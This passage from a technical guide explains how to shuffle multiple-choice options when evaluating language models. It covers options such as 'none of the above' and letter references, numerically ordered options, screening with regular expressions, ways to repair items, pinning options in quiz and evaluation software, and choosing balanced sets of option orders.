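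The gap between 6.8% and 4.1% is more likely due to how Hanna and Feng sampled MMLU than to chance. At a rate of 4.1%, their sample of 1,140 should contain about 46 such items, give or take about 7, but they found 78. They took 20 items from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so small subjects counted as much as large ones, unlike in the full set. This matters because relational options are concentrated in certain subjects. Tam and colleagues found "none of the above" in 352 MMLU items, 2.5% of the total, but in 33% of the conceptual physics questions, 22% of those on moral disputes and 19% of those on electrical engineering. The two searches probably also used somewhat different patterns, which could account for some of the gap.

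Both shares can be right, and which one applies depends on how the evaluator calculates the score. If every item counts equally, about 4% is the better guess. If the evaluator averages the scores of the 57 subjects, relational items get a weight closer to 7%. Both figures may be too low for references in general, because an option that reads "A and C" doesn't match the type of wording Hanna and Feng describe, and neither search was designed to find stems that mention a letter.

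In 41 of Hanna and Feng's 78 items, a relational option was the correct answer. If such options were correct no more often than others, we would expect about 20. Of these 41 answers, 37 were at D, three at C, one at B and none at A. Most therefore start where their wording makes sense, and most shuffles will move them elsewhere. Items whose correct answer is at D also differ in kind from the rest, and an evaluator who compares accuracy by position in the original order can mistake this difference for position bias.

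Question sets written by a language model can have the same problem. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law with questions generated by GPT-4o, found 18 items with options such as "Both options a) and b) are possible" and exempted those options from the full shuffle.

### A physics exam that moved "none of the above"

*A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) includes questions in which "None of the above" is not the last option. The researchers made five versions of a 100-question multiple-choice exam by shuffling the options. Five models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged above 80% on these versions. The researchers then replaced the correct option in every question with "None of the above", leaving it wherever the shuffle had put the correct option.

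One question asks which particle an electric field can't accelerate. The answer is the neutron, and the wrong options are protons, electrons and positrons. In the first version, neutrons were option (a), so replacing them with "None of the above" left that option with nothing above it. In the second version, "None of the above" was option (b), with only protons above it. In the other three, it was option (d), (b) and (c), respectively.

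Since "None of the above" was always the keyed answer, the item still had one right answer in four of the five versions. In the first version, whether it did depends on how one reads "above" when it refers to nothing. The researchers checked that the correct options were spread fairly evenly across positions, so about a quarter of the questions in each version probably listed the phrase first.

All five models did much worse after the replacement, which the researchers treat as a test of deductive reasoning because the model has to rule out every other option. Asking for an explanation and a step-by-step solution raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 24% to 68% on the 17 questions that required calculation, but changed the overall scores of o1-preview and GPT-4o by only about one percentage point.

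But the modified exam required models both to reject every ordinary option and to make sense of a phrase in an unusual place. A version with the phrase always last would have separated these two difficulties, but the researchers didn't run one.

### How models handle these options

Other tests suggest that rejecting every option is the main difficulty. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used wording that doesn't depend on the option's position, and accuracy on English MMLU still fell by an average of 57% of its original value. GPT-4o fell from 84% to 58%, o3-mini from 89% to 65%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 66% to 9%, well below chance. A misplaced phrase can't explain these losses, and it probably doesn't explain most of the decline on the physics exam.

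*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) removes one option at random, whether right or wrong, and always adds "None of the above" at the end of the list. Across 18 open-weight models, average accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, from 70.8% to 58.5%. Most of the prompts included a solved example in which "None of the above" was correct, so the models had usually seen that it could be the answer. Three closed models, tested with step-by-step reasoning on fewer benchmarks, lost between 3.9 points (GPT-4o) and 8.2 points (GPT-4o-mini).

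The average combines two kinds of replacement that affect accuracy very differently. Tam and colleagues tested them separately on 28 models. Accuracy dropped by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the key, and stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong option. If the same holds for *WiCkeD*, most of the 12-point drop comes from the items that lost their original key. These are about a quarter of the altered items in a four-option test, so the loss on them would be around 50 points.

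Replacing the key with "None of the above" requires that all the remaining options be wrong, regardless of their order. In an example from Tam and colleagues, the question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate with the basic structure of its kind. The key is "a fetus", and another option is "an embryo". Without "a fetus", "an embryo" becomes a reasonable answer and "None of the above" is no longer clearly right. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find items where the key is only the best of several acceptable options, and left those items unchanged. These items made up about 20% of MMLU.

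Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested more kinds of relational option on four benchmarks, using open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They put "All of the above" last, and "Both A and B" third or fourth in a four-option list, so that each came after the options it referred to. They allowed "None of these" in any position.

- "None of these" in place of a wrong option slightly raised accuracy for most models on three of the benchmarks.
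- "None of these" in place of the key lowered it substantially on the same three.
- "All of the above" and "Both A and B", both always wrong, generally lowered accuracy on MMLU and on MUSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro they made little difference.

The pattern for "None of these" reversed on MUSR, where accuracy fell when the phrase was a wrong option and rose when it was the correct answer. Kodavali and Singh report that with only two or three options, the models favored "None of these" regardless of the other options. This preference would produce both changes, so the higher accuracy on MUSR is not evidence that the models had learned to reject wrong answers.

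In the "All of the above" example that Kodavali and Singh print, the remaining options are in a different order from the original, and the correct one has moved from A to B. If the other questions were also reordered, some of the decline may be due to ordinary sensitivity to order.

An older test, *A Study on the Vulnerability of Test Questions against ChatGPT-based Cheating* (2024), also found a preference for relational options. When option D was "None of the above" or "All of the above" and was wrong, ChatGPT chose it 81% of the time. When "None of the above" was correct, ChatGPT chose it 77% of the time, far more often than the substitution tests would suggest. Those questions may have been easier, or questions written with "None of the above" as the answer may differ from questions whose original answer was removed.

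Existing relational items seem to cause less trouble than the artificial ones. On Hanna and Feng's 78 MMLU items in their original order, GPT-4.1 mini scored 75.6%, compared with 81.8% on the whole sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.3% against 84.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 64.1% against 74.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B 57.7% against 59.1%. Each score on the 78 items is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

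The wording of a "None of the above" option can also affect a model's score. Tam and colleagues tested three models with four phrasings of this option as the correct answer. Llama 8B scored 32% with "None of the above", 26% with a phrase meaning that no option is correct, and 13% with "Answer not found". Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with the phrase meaning that no option is correct than with "None of the above". Replacing "None of the above" with wording that stays correct in any position may therefore make the item easier or harder for a given model, so evaluators should use the new wording in every order, including the original.

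## Numbers, ranges and other options with a natural order

The option "1901", unlike "None of the above", means the same thing wherever it appears in the list, so shuffling numbers, dates or ranges usually doesn't change which one is correct. Question writers tend to put such options in ascending order, as they do with the points of a scale, such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe". A shuffled list loses that order and takes longer to search, so the question may be harder than the original.

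Nearly every shuffle has this effect. Of the 24 orders of four numbers, only two run straight up or straight down.

### Four ranges, sorted and shuffled

Here is an item with the stem "When did Australia's colonies form a federation?" The year was 1901.

| Label | Sorted | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| A | Before 1850 | 1950 or later |
| B | 1850 to 1899 | 1850 to 1899 |
| C | 1900 to 1949 | Before 1850 |
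| D | 1950 or later | 1900 to 1949 |

Someone who knows the year can go down the sorted list and stop at the first range that doesn't end before 1901. A and B end too early, so the answer is C. The reader doesn't need to read D or check that C starts early enough, because C starts just where B ends.

This shortcut gives the wrong answer in the shuffled list. "1950 or later" doesn't end before 1901, so the reader would stop at A. To be safe, the reader has to compare 1901 with both ends of each range, and the right range comes last in this order. The shortcut works only if the key is above "1950 or later", as it is in 12 of the 24 orders and three of the four rotations.

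A reader who remembers only "around 1900" also does better with the sorted list, where the two candidates are next to each other.

The correct answer is "1900 to 1949" in all 24 orders, so a reader who chooses C in the sorted list and A in the shuffled one has made a real mistake. But the mistake may come from searching the shuffled list as if it were sorted, rather than from a preference for A.

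Language models may not have the same trouble, because a model has the whole list in its input before it answers and need not go through it line by line. But if most numeric options in its training data were sorted, a jumbled list is unusual input, and that alone might reduce its accuracy.

### When the order decides the key

Reordering can change the key of some items with numeric options. Suppose the question is which postal band is the first that applies to a 3 kg parcel, and the bands are "up to 2 kg", "up to 5 kg", "up to 10 kg" and "up to 20 kg". In the sorted list, the key is "up to 5 kg". But the parcel also fits the two larger bands, so after a shuffle the answer is whichever of the three is listed first. "Up to 5 kg" remains the key in 8 of the 24 orders and 2 of the 4 rotations. In general, if $m$ of the options apply, the key stays the same in $1/m$ of all orders.

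If the stem asks only which band applies, three options are literally true in every order, including the original. Readers overlook this defect in the sorted list because they know how such tables work. Asking for the *smallest* band that applies would make the same option correct in any order.

Ranges that don't overlap avoid the problem. Schmauder, Daugherty and colleagues (2025), in *The Art and Science of Item Writing*, a review of guidelines for multiple-choice questions, recommend such ranges, for example "less than 1.0", "1.0 to 1.9" and "2.0 or more". These suit values with one decimal place, but a value of 1.95 would fall between two of them, whatever order the options are in.

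An open-ended option is safe to reorder if it states its own limit, as "1950 or later" does. The meaning of "more than this" depends on the option above it. For example, a question might ask how many players a netball team has on court, with the options 5, 7, 9 and "more than this". The correct answer is 7, but in 6 of the 24 possible orders "more than this" comes directly below 5, so it means "more than five" and is also true. In another 6 orders it comes first and has nothing to refer to.

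The stem can also depend on the order. The key to "Which is the first prime number in this list?" is 11 when the options are listed as 9, 11, 12 and 13, but it becomes 13 in the half of all orders that put 13 before 11. Reordering does less harm when the stem only says that the options run from lowest to highest. It makes that statement false without changing the key, though a reader who relies on the statement may choose the wrong option.

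### Why test writers sort their options

The advice to sort options is old and widespread. Nova Southeastern University's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice as Derived from 46 Authoritative Textbooks* reproduces Haladyna and Downing's 1989 list of recommendations, which includes putting options in logical or numerical order and avoiding overlap between them. In *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. Agreement among textbooks is good evidence of what teachers of testing recommend, but not of how much sorting helps.

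Schmauder and colleagues justify the rule by saying students may overlook an option in a disorganized list. They also warn that automatic shuffling by testing platforms can undo the order. Radiopaedia's *Question 1261*, a quiz question about writing quiz questions, gives two reasons for sorting: the list takes less effort to read, and the position of the correct answer is more random because the writer no longer chooses it.

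The second reason is weaker than it seems when the options are numbers. If a writer always includes wrong values both above and below the right one, the key will never be first or last in a sorted list, and a model that favors B and C will score higher as a result.

Some guides extend the rule to options with no natural order. The Medical College of Wisconsin asks for logical order or, if there is none, alphabetical order. Shuffling an alphabetical list of diagnoses probably makes little difference to a reader, because few people look for an answer by its first letter.

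### Experiments with people

Huntley and Welch (1993), in *Numerical Answer Options*, tested the rule. They used 32 mathematics items to make four test units of 16 items each, two with the numeric options in ascending or descending order and two with the options in random order. About 300 people took each unit as part of a trial of new questions for the ACT, an American college admission test.

Random order made the items no harder on average, and 99% of the examinees finished. But the items in random order had higher *biserial correlations*, meaning that success on an item was more closely tied to general ability in mathematics. Huntley and Welch conclude that jumbled numbers may hinder weaker examinees but not stronger ones, and they advise item writers to keep a logical order.

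That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the result. If the weaker examinees lost ground while average difficulty stayed the same, the stronger ones must have gained, and it is hard to see why a jumbled list would help them. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so the shift may have been small. With 300 people per unit, even a difference of eight points on a single item could be due to chance. Testers usually welcome a higher biserial correlation, because the item then separates strong from weak examinees better. Huntley and Welch regard it as a fault here because they don't count finding a number in a jumbled list as mathematics.

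Their test also left people enough time, and nearly everybody finished it. In *Multiple-Choice Randomization*, McLeod, Zhang and Yu raise the possibility that logical or numerical order improves scores, and they connect it with speed. A sorted list that saves a few seconds per question would matter most in a test that many people can't finish.

Larger experiments have looked at rearranged options in general. *Does Rearranging Multiple‐Choice Item Response Options Affect Item and Test Performance?* (Wang, 2019) compared a test with three rearranged versions of it, using equivalent samples of about 1,200 people, and found very small differences for single items and for the whole test. But *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (Lions, Dartnell and colleagues, 2023) reports from a national test that the positions of the correct and wrong options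 do influence answers. It describes earlier research as inconclusive, perhaps because few experiments used large samples under real conditions. The position of the correct option is separate from whether the list is sorted, but a shuffle changes both.

### A physics survey with nine shuffled questions

Ene and Webb (2019), in *A tale of two test setups*, analyzed the answers of 3,480 students at Texas A&M University to a 31-question survey on electricity and magnetism. Until the summer of 2016, the survey ran on WebAssign, a commercial platform, which showed all the questions on one page in their usual order and shuffled the options of nine of them. After that, it ran on the university's own platform, which shuffled the questions and showed them one at a time but kept every option in place.

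The WebAssign team picked the nine questions, and Ene and Webb don't say why. The layout may partly explain the choice. For 18 of the questions, students chose a letter from a drop-down menu, so shuffling the menu alone would have been pointless. Only 13 questions had the text of each option beside its button. WebAssign shuffles such options unless the question's author fixes their order, so whoever wrote the other four may have fixed theirs. Nothing indicates that anyone sorted the questions by whether their options had a natural order.

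Shuffling only the options had no significant effect on the scores of students who took more than about 13.5 seconds per question, but it did affect the scores of faster students, many of whom were guessing by position. One question had eight similar formulas in shuffled order, with "none of the above" always last. Among low scorers, the fast students chose one of the first four positions 71% of the time, while the slower ones did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. One student who answered A throughout scored 8 because the shuffle had moved some of the correct answers to A. Others who answered A throughout usually scored 5.

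On two hard questions with long options, careful students did better on WebAssign, which shuffled the options, than on the university platform, which kept them fixed. On one question, the second-highest quarter of students scored 33% on WebAssign and 17% on the university platform. On the other, the top quarter scored 38% and 22%.

Ene and Webb attribute the difference to the shuffled questions, which forced students to jump between topics, and say that interviews with two students confirmed this. A third question supports their explanation, because its options stayed in place on both platforms and the top quarter's score still fell from 76% to 64%. But option order could also have had an effect. Ene and Webb noticed that some strong students chose a tempting wrong option listed above the correct one, and believe that these students stopped reading partway down the list. In the fixed order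 the correct option always came late, whereas shuffling would sometimes have put it above the tempting one. Question order and option order both changed between the platforms, so the data can't separate their effects.

The options described in the study are mostly sentences, formulas and diagrams. The study provides evidence about shuffling and hurried readers, but only Huntley and Welch tested sorted numbers.

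### The comparison nobody seems to have made with models

No published experiment appears to compare sorted with shuffled numeric options for language models, although a larger study could easily include one. Ordinary shuffling tests include many numeric items but don't isolate them. Gupta and colleagues, for example, randomly chose one of the 24 possible orders for each MMLU item, whatever its options were. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found that shuffling changed the average accuracy of two models on six sets of medical questions by less than one point. However, gains and losses on single items can cancel in an average, and the comparison wasn't about numbers.

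Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's results weakly suggest that order may matter more when the options are numbers. GPT-4 was more accurate on chemistry than on professional law, yet the gap between its best and worst orders was much wider in chemistry, at 42 points against 25. Chemistry questions offer numbers as options more often than law questions do, but the two subjects also differ in many other ways.

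A proper test would have to break the sorting without moving the key. Suppose the options are 12, 18, 24 and 36, and the key is 18. Six orders have 18 in second place. One of them is sorted and the other five are jumbled, for example 36, 18, 12, 24. Let $s_i$ be the model's accuracy on item $i$ with the sorted list, and $u_i$ its average accuracy over the five jumbled lists. The benefit of sorting over $N$ items is then

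$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - u_i).$$

The evaluator should repeat the comparison with the descending list, where 18 comes third, against the five jumbled lists that have 18 third. If only the ascending list helps, the reason may be the position of the most tempting wrong number in that list. The items should be new, since a model may have memorized the published order of old ones. The correct answers should include the smallest and largest values as often as the middle ones.

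About 1,000 items would be enough for a useful answer. If a tenth of them switch between right and wrong when any one jumbled list replaces the sorted list, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.1/1000}$, or one percentage point. For models that write out their reasoning, its length would also be worth recording, because a jumbled list might lead to longer reasoning without causing more errors.

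### Keeping the order or shuffling anyway

Until somebody runs that test, the evaluator has to choose without knowing how much sorting matters.

Keeping the options in their natural order preserves the item as written, but the key is then always in the same place. If a model favors C and the key is at C, the evaluator can't tell whether the model knows the answer. Reversing the list helps a little, because it moves the key while keeping the options sorted. With four options, however, it only swaps A with D and B with C, so a key at B or C never reaches either end. Survey researchers also distinguish reversing options from shuffling them. In *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions*, Robie, Meade and colleagues (2022) tested agreement scales that were randomly ascending or descending separately from scales with fully shuffled options.

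Shuffling ordered options still puts the key in every position, and a changed answer still proves at least one error if the item has none of the defects described above. However, a lower score after shuffling may reflect a preference for certain positions, the loss of the sorting, or both. Shuffled scores are also harder to compare with scores from the original order. Cizek (1994), in *The Effect of Altering the Position of Options in a Multiple-Choice Examination*, describes a common rule in human testing for putting two versions of an exam on the same scale. The questions they share must be identical, which in practice includes the order of the options.

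Shuffling is better for testing whether a model's choice depends on order, because the test requires the correct answer to stay the same, not the sorting, and ascending and descending order alone give too few arrangements to compare. The natural order is safer for a score that readers will compare with published or human results. In a shuffled test, it makes sense to report numeric items separately. If the model's answers to them change much more often than its answers to equally hard items with unordered options, the loss of sorting is a likely cause.

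## Screening and repairing items before shuffling

An evaluator can find most order-dependent items before the first shuffle, in five steps.

1. Search the options and stems for wording that refers to other options.
2. Have a person or a language model read the items for references that the search can't find.
3. Sort the items by whether they can be shuffled freely, partly or not at all.
4. Repair the items that can't be shuffled freely, or leave them out.
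5. Check the key of every repaired item again.

### Four search patterns

A regular expression is a pattern that a program can search for in text. These four, in Python's notation, match much of the common English wording.

```
place         \b(all|none|both|neither|any)\s+(of\s+)?(the\s+)?(above|these|those)\b
letter pair   \b[A-E]\s+(and|or|nor)\s+[A-E]
bracket       \b[A-Ea-e]\)
named letter  \b([Oo]ption|[Aa]nswer|[Cc]hoice|[Ss]tatement)\s+[A-E]\b
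```

In these patterns, `\b` marks the edge of a word, `\s+` matches one or more spaces, `[A-E]` matches any capital letter from A to E, and the vertical bar separates alternatives. Only the "place" search should ignore capitalization. The "named letter" search is mainly for stems.

| Pattern | True hit | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "None of the above" | "All those aged 18 or over" | "Every answer is correct" |
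| Letter pair | "Both A and B" | "Vitamin A and B12" | "The first and the third" |
| Bracket | "Both (a) and (b)" | "Article 5(b)" | "Both a and b" |
| Named letter | "Which option contradicts statement A?" | "Who makes statement A in the passage?" | "Which option contradicts the first one?" |

If somebody is going to read the matches, the patterns should be broad, because a false alarm takes a few seconds to read, whereas a miss puts a broken item into the test. Adding `\b` to the end of "letter pair" excludes "Vitamin A and B12", because the B there is only part of a word, but "Vitamins A and D" still matches. Requiring the word "both" would exclude that too, but it would also miss the option "A and C" in the item about prime numbers.

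Ten-option items use the letters A to J, so a search for references to option letters will also match the "I" in "I and II only". That phrase usually refers to numbered statements in the stem. When it does, the item is safe to shuffle, because those statements stay in place when the options move.

### What the search leaves behind

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 70 of them relational. The search finds 60 of the 70 and wrongly flags 10 others.

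| | Relational | Not relational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 920 | 930 |

*Recall* is the share of relational items that the search flags, here 60 of 70, or 86%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are relational. It is also 60 of 70, because the search misses ten relational items and wrongly flags ten others. If the evaluator sets aside every flagged item and shuffles the rest, the ten missed items are among the 930 shuffled (1.1%) and can still break.

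Ten items hardly affect an accuracy score but can greatly change a flip rate. If a model reads all ten correctly and changes its answer each time, they add 1.1 percentage points to its flip rate. That is negligible for the small models in the LSAT test, which changed 25% to 30% of their answers. But the steadiest frontier model in that test changed only 0.5%, so the same ten items would triple its flip rate.

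In practice the evaluator doesn't know the recall, since nobody has counted the misses. Reading a random 100 of the 930 unflagged items is a weak check, because the sample has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of the ten missed items.

One unusual way to test a filter is to run it on both a benchmark and its translation. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used regular expressions, which they don't print, to remove relational items from MMLU and from a professional Spanish translation of it. The filter kept 13,470 items in English and 13,449 in Spanish, but only 13,346 in both, so 124 items passed only in English and 103 only in Spanish.

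A translated item should be relational in both languages or in neither, so the filter was probably wrong about most of these 227 items in one of the languages. They are about a third of the 696 items it flagged in at least one language. The counts don't show whether these errors were misses or false alarms, but they are a good reason not to rely on pattern matching alone.

### Reading the items

A reviewer can catch references that have no fixed wording, such as "the same, but twice a day", "more than this", overlapping postal bands, and a stem that asks for the first prime number in the list. For each option, the reviewer should ask whether it would make the same claim if the other options were hidden. If it wouldn't, the reviewer should then work out which orders preserve its meaning.

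Many problems become obvious when the reviewer sees each item with its last option moved to the top. The reviewer should also check the worked examples in the prompt and any notes for the grader, since these may refer to options by letter too.

A language model can read all 930 unflagged items cheaply, and a person can then check the ones it reports. A model other than the one under test is preferable, because the model under test may miss the same references when reviewing an item as when answering it. The evaluator can estimate the reviewing model's recall by mixing in relational items that the search found, although these may be easier to spot than the ones the search missed.

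### Sorting and repairing

The reviewer then assigns each item to one of three groups.

- **Freely shufflable:** every option keeps its meaning in any order. This group includes the false alarms and items with "none of the other options".
- **Partly shufflable:** some orders are safe. An item that ends with "none of the above" can have its other options shuffled.
- **Fixed:** the original order is the only safe one, or nearly so. The prime-number item, with both "A and C" and "A and B" among its five options, keeps every meaning in only 2 of its 120 orders.

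Repairs differ in how they affect the item and the item set as a whole. The table assumes four options.

| Repair | Effect on the item | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | None | Fewer items, especially in subjects where relational options are common |
| Keep the original order | None | Full set, but this item can't reveal sensitivity to order |
| Pin the last option and shuffle the rest | Same wording, 6 of 24 orders | Full set, but one content never moves |
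| Change "all of the above" to "all of the other options" | New wording, all 24 orders | Full set, but less comparable with published scores |
| Update the letters to follow the order | "Both A and B" may become "Both A and D", all 24 orders | Full set, but one option's text differs between orders |
| Replace the letters with what they refer to | "A and C" becomes "2 and 3", all 24 orders | Full set, but the item may be easier |
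| Delete the relational option | Three options, so guessing succeeds 33% of the time instead of 25% | Loses the items where that option was the key |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues used the last of these on their own set of Spanish university entrance questions. Almost every psychology question had "None of the other answers" as its fourth option, so discarding every question with that option would have removed nearly all of the subject. The researchers deleted the option when it was wrong and discarded the question when it was right. Together with the ordinary filter, this left 950 of 1,003 questions.

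For most benchmarks, the best default is to pin final "above" options in place and keep items with letter references in their original order. Neither repair changes the wording, and rewording can affect a model's score. Rewriting an item makes sense when the evaluator needs each option to appear in every position. Leaving items out is reasonable when testing only order sensitivity, but it makes a benchmark score harder to compare with others.

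Pinning an option such as "none of the above" in place is enough only if it comes last. If it is third of four, the fourth option must also stay in place, or it may move above the phrase. Only the first two options can then swap, which leaves two possible orders. Pinning "both A and B" at the end doesn't help if the contents of A and B still change.

Rewriting can remove the right answer from an item with two relational options. Suppose a question asks which animals are mammals and offers "whale", "bat", "all of the above" and "none of the above". The third option is correct, since it covers the whale and the bat. If it becomes "all of the other options", it also covers "none of the above", which is false, and the item no longer has a correct answer. Changing it to "both the whale and the bat" would keep it correct.

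A script that updates every matching letter will also change letters that don't refer to options. If the contents of A and B move to C and D, for example, it will change "Vitamin A and B12" to "Vitamin C and D12". A person should therefore approve each reference before the script edits it. The script also has to track options by number, because an option can't be identified by its original text once that text has been edited.

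After the repair, a reviewer who hasn't seen the key should answer the item in at least two of its permitted orders, including one with the relational option as high in the list as the repair allows. The reviewer should choose the same content each time, and it should match the key. A script can check that the key still appears exactly once in the list and that the scoring letter points to it. The reviewer may also find keys that were wrong from the start. A lawyer who reviewed 33 generated questions for *LegalBench.PT* found wrong answers in four.

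### The procedure in LegalBench.PT

The Portuguese benchmark's options needed shuffling because GPT-4o tended to make the second option correct when it wrote the questions. For the 18 relational questions, the researchers wrote a rule for each type of reference.

To find references to option letters, they searched every option with the pattern `\s+[a-z]\)\s*`, which matches a space, a lowercase letter and a closing bracket. It matches both references in "Ambas as opções a) e b) são possíveis" ("Both options a) and b) are possible"). If any option matched, they kept the question's options in their original order.

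The other rule matched options that contained both "anteriores" ("above" or "previous") and either "nenhum" ("none") or "todas" ("all"). Every matching option was last in its list, so the researchers left it there and shuffled the ones before it. They shuffled all the options in the remaining questions.

These short patterns suited questions that one model had written in a fairly uniform style, but they would do worse elsewhere. The letter pattern misses capitals and "(a)", where a bracket rather than a space comes before the letter. It would also match "alínea b)", the usual way to cite a subparagraph of a Portuguese statute. The researchers had already removed questions that cited particular articles and laws by number, which probably prevented most of these false matches. Any that remained would only have left a sound question unshuffled.

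The questions that kept their original order still reflect any preference GPT-4o had for the second position. This hardly matters here because there are at most 18 such questions in a benchmark of 4,723. Relational options are far more common in MMLU, so the evaluator should recount the key positions there after the repairs.

### Pinning in quiz software

Teachers who shuffle exams have the same problem, and their software has dealt with it for years. IMS Global's *IMS Question and Test Interoperability (QTI)* (2022) sets out version 3.0 of a standard format for exchanging questions between testing programs. Each option can have a `fixed` attribute. If it is true, the option must stay in its position even when the question as a whole allows shuffling. The default is false, which leaves the option "free to be shuffled."

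The attribute can keep "none of the above" at the end of a list. It can also keep a letter reference such as "both A and B" correct if the author fixes the options that the reference names. In a four-option item, only the other two options can then swap places, which leaves two orders.

Two widely used platforms let authors fix an option's position. *Randomizing the Order of Choices*, a guide for the testing platform TAO, uses "None of the above" as its example of an option to fix. Once the author turns on shuffling, a symbol appears beside each option, and clicking it pins that option in place. The learning platform Canvas has two quiz systems, New Quizzes and Classic Quizzes. Both can shuffle options, but only New Quizzes lets authors lock an option's position, according to the Gwenna Moss Centre for Teaching and Learning's *Shuffling Questions and Answer Options in Canvas Quizzes*.

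Survey software has a related setting for options with a natural order. *SURVEYMAN* (Tosch and Berger, 2014) presents a language for writing surveys in a spreadsheet. By default, the program shows each respondent the options in a random order. If the survey writer marks them as `ORDERED`, it shows them either forwards or backwards, which suits agreement scales and ranges such as "1-2 hours per week". To fix a single order, the survey writer must also set `RANDOMIZE` to false. The `ORDERED` setting alone wouldn't keep "none of the above" last, because the program could reverse the list and show it first.

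All of these settings depend on an author who knows which options must stay in place. An evaluator who downloads a benchmark usually gets only the texts and the answer key, so they have to identify those options during screening.

### Shuffling in tools for testing language models

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a built-in shuffle for answer options. UK AISI's *Datasets* explains that the shuffle also updates the letter of the correct answer, which prevents the scoring error described for the Australian item. But UK AISI's *inspect_ai.dataset*, the reference for these functions, lists only an optional random seed as a setting for the shuffle itself, with no equivalent of `fixed`. An option that reads "both A and B" or "none of the above" therefore moves like any other, and its text stays the same.

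The evaluator can work around this by reordering the options while loading the data. Inspect accepts a custom function that turns each record into a test item. The function below assumes that screening stored each item's group in a field called `group`, as "free", "pin last" or "fixed".

```python
import random
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample

rng = random.Random(42)

def record_to_sample(record):
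    options = list(record["options"])
    key = options[record["answer"]]      # answer counts from 0
    last = [options.pop()] if record["group"] == "pin last" else []
    if record["group"] != "fixed":
        rng.shuffle(options)
    options += last
    return Sample(
        input=record["question"],
        choices=options,
        target="ABCDEFGHIJ"[options.index(key)],
    )
```

The built-in shuffle must then stay off, or it will undo the pinning. UK AISI's multiple-choice component adds the option letters, so the option texts shouldn't contain them. This method therefore moves the contents under fixed letters. Moving whole lines, letters included, would need a custom prompt.

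In lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used program for running benchmarks, the same code fits naturally in the `process_docs` function. In the example in lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task*, this function returns the question, the list of options and the number of the correct one, so the evaluator can reorder the list there and update the number. The template in *Concepts & Architecture* then labels the options A to D in the order it receives them.

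HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has a function called `get_instances` that returns each question with a list of possible answers and can tag the right one "correct", according to CRFM's *Code Structure*. The tag moves with the option, so an evaluator who reorders the list there has no letter to update. systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* reports that HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 and that Stanford plans no new features, so if HELM lacks a way to pin options in place, it is unlikely to gain one.

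With any of these tools, the evaluator should print some finished prompts from each group before the full run and compare them with the stored keys. A later step in the program may reorder the options again, which is easier to notice when "none of the above" has moved to the top than in an ordinary item.

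## Choosing the orders and combining the answers

After screening the items, the evaluator has to choose which orders to run and how to combine the answers to each item into one result. Running every order is rarely possible, since ten options can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

### Six sets of orders

A set of orders is *balanced* if each option's content appears equally often at every position. The table compares six common or useful choices by the number of model calls per item.

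| Orders | Calls, 4 options | Calls, 10 options | Balanced | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 1 | Only on average over many items | Everything within the item |
| Key at each position in turn | 4 | 10 | For the key only | Usually the sequence of the wrong options |
| One order and its reversal | 2 | 2 | No | Which options are neighbors |
| All rotations | 4 | 10 | Yes | Which option follows which, except at the wrap |
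| Neighbor-balanced square | 4 | 10 | Yes | Little that involves only two options |
| All orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | Yes | Nothing |

If the evaluator can run the orders of an item together, computing time grows more slowly than the number of calls. As *Bits or permutations?* points out, the computer then reads the model's weights only once for all the orders, and the orders share the part of the prompt before the options.

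**One random order** per item is enough to estimate a model's average score over all orders. If the script draws a new order for each item, the expected score equals that average, and the draw only adds noise. Suppose a model gets 250 of 1,000 items right in half of their orders, and its answers to the other 750 don't depend on order. The random draw then adds a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. However, you can't tell from one order per item which answers depend on the order.

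**Placing the key at each position** measures how accuracy varies with the key's position, but it treats the wrong options unequally. If Canberra moves down the list while the other cities keep their sequence, Sydney is first in three of the four orders and Hobart never is. A model that favors A will therefore choose Sydney more often than Hobart just because of where they are listed. The evaluator also has to know the key in advance, so this method can't be used to answer a question whose answer is unknown.

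**An order and its reversal** require only two calls, but Canberra is second in one and third in the other, so it is never first or last. With an odd number of options, the middle one stays in the same position.

Using the original order and its reversal is still better than using two random orders. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, tested ten models with fewer than ten billion parameters on 17 tasks, using every possible option order. They checked how well smaller sets of orders predicted the share of items whose answer changed in any order. The original order and its reversal accounted for 83% of the variation across models and tasks, a random pair for 48%, and all rotations for 95%. Random pairs probably do worse partly because two random orders of four options leave about one option in place on average.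 Across 100 random pairs, the measured share of changed answers varied a lot, while mean accuracy hardly varied.

**All rotations** put each option at each position once but keep the options in the same cyclic order. In the four rotations of the Australian item, Sydney is directly above Canberra three times and is never next to Perth. If a model tends to pick Sydney when it comes just before Canberra, that tendency affects three of the four rotations.

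**A neighbor-balanced square** avoids this at the same cost. Here is one for the Australian item.

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
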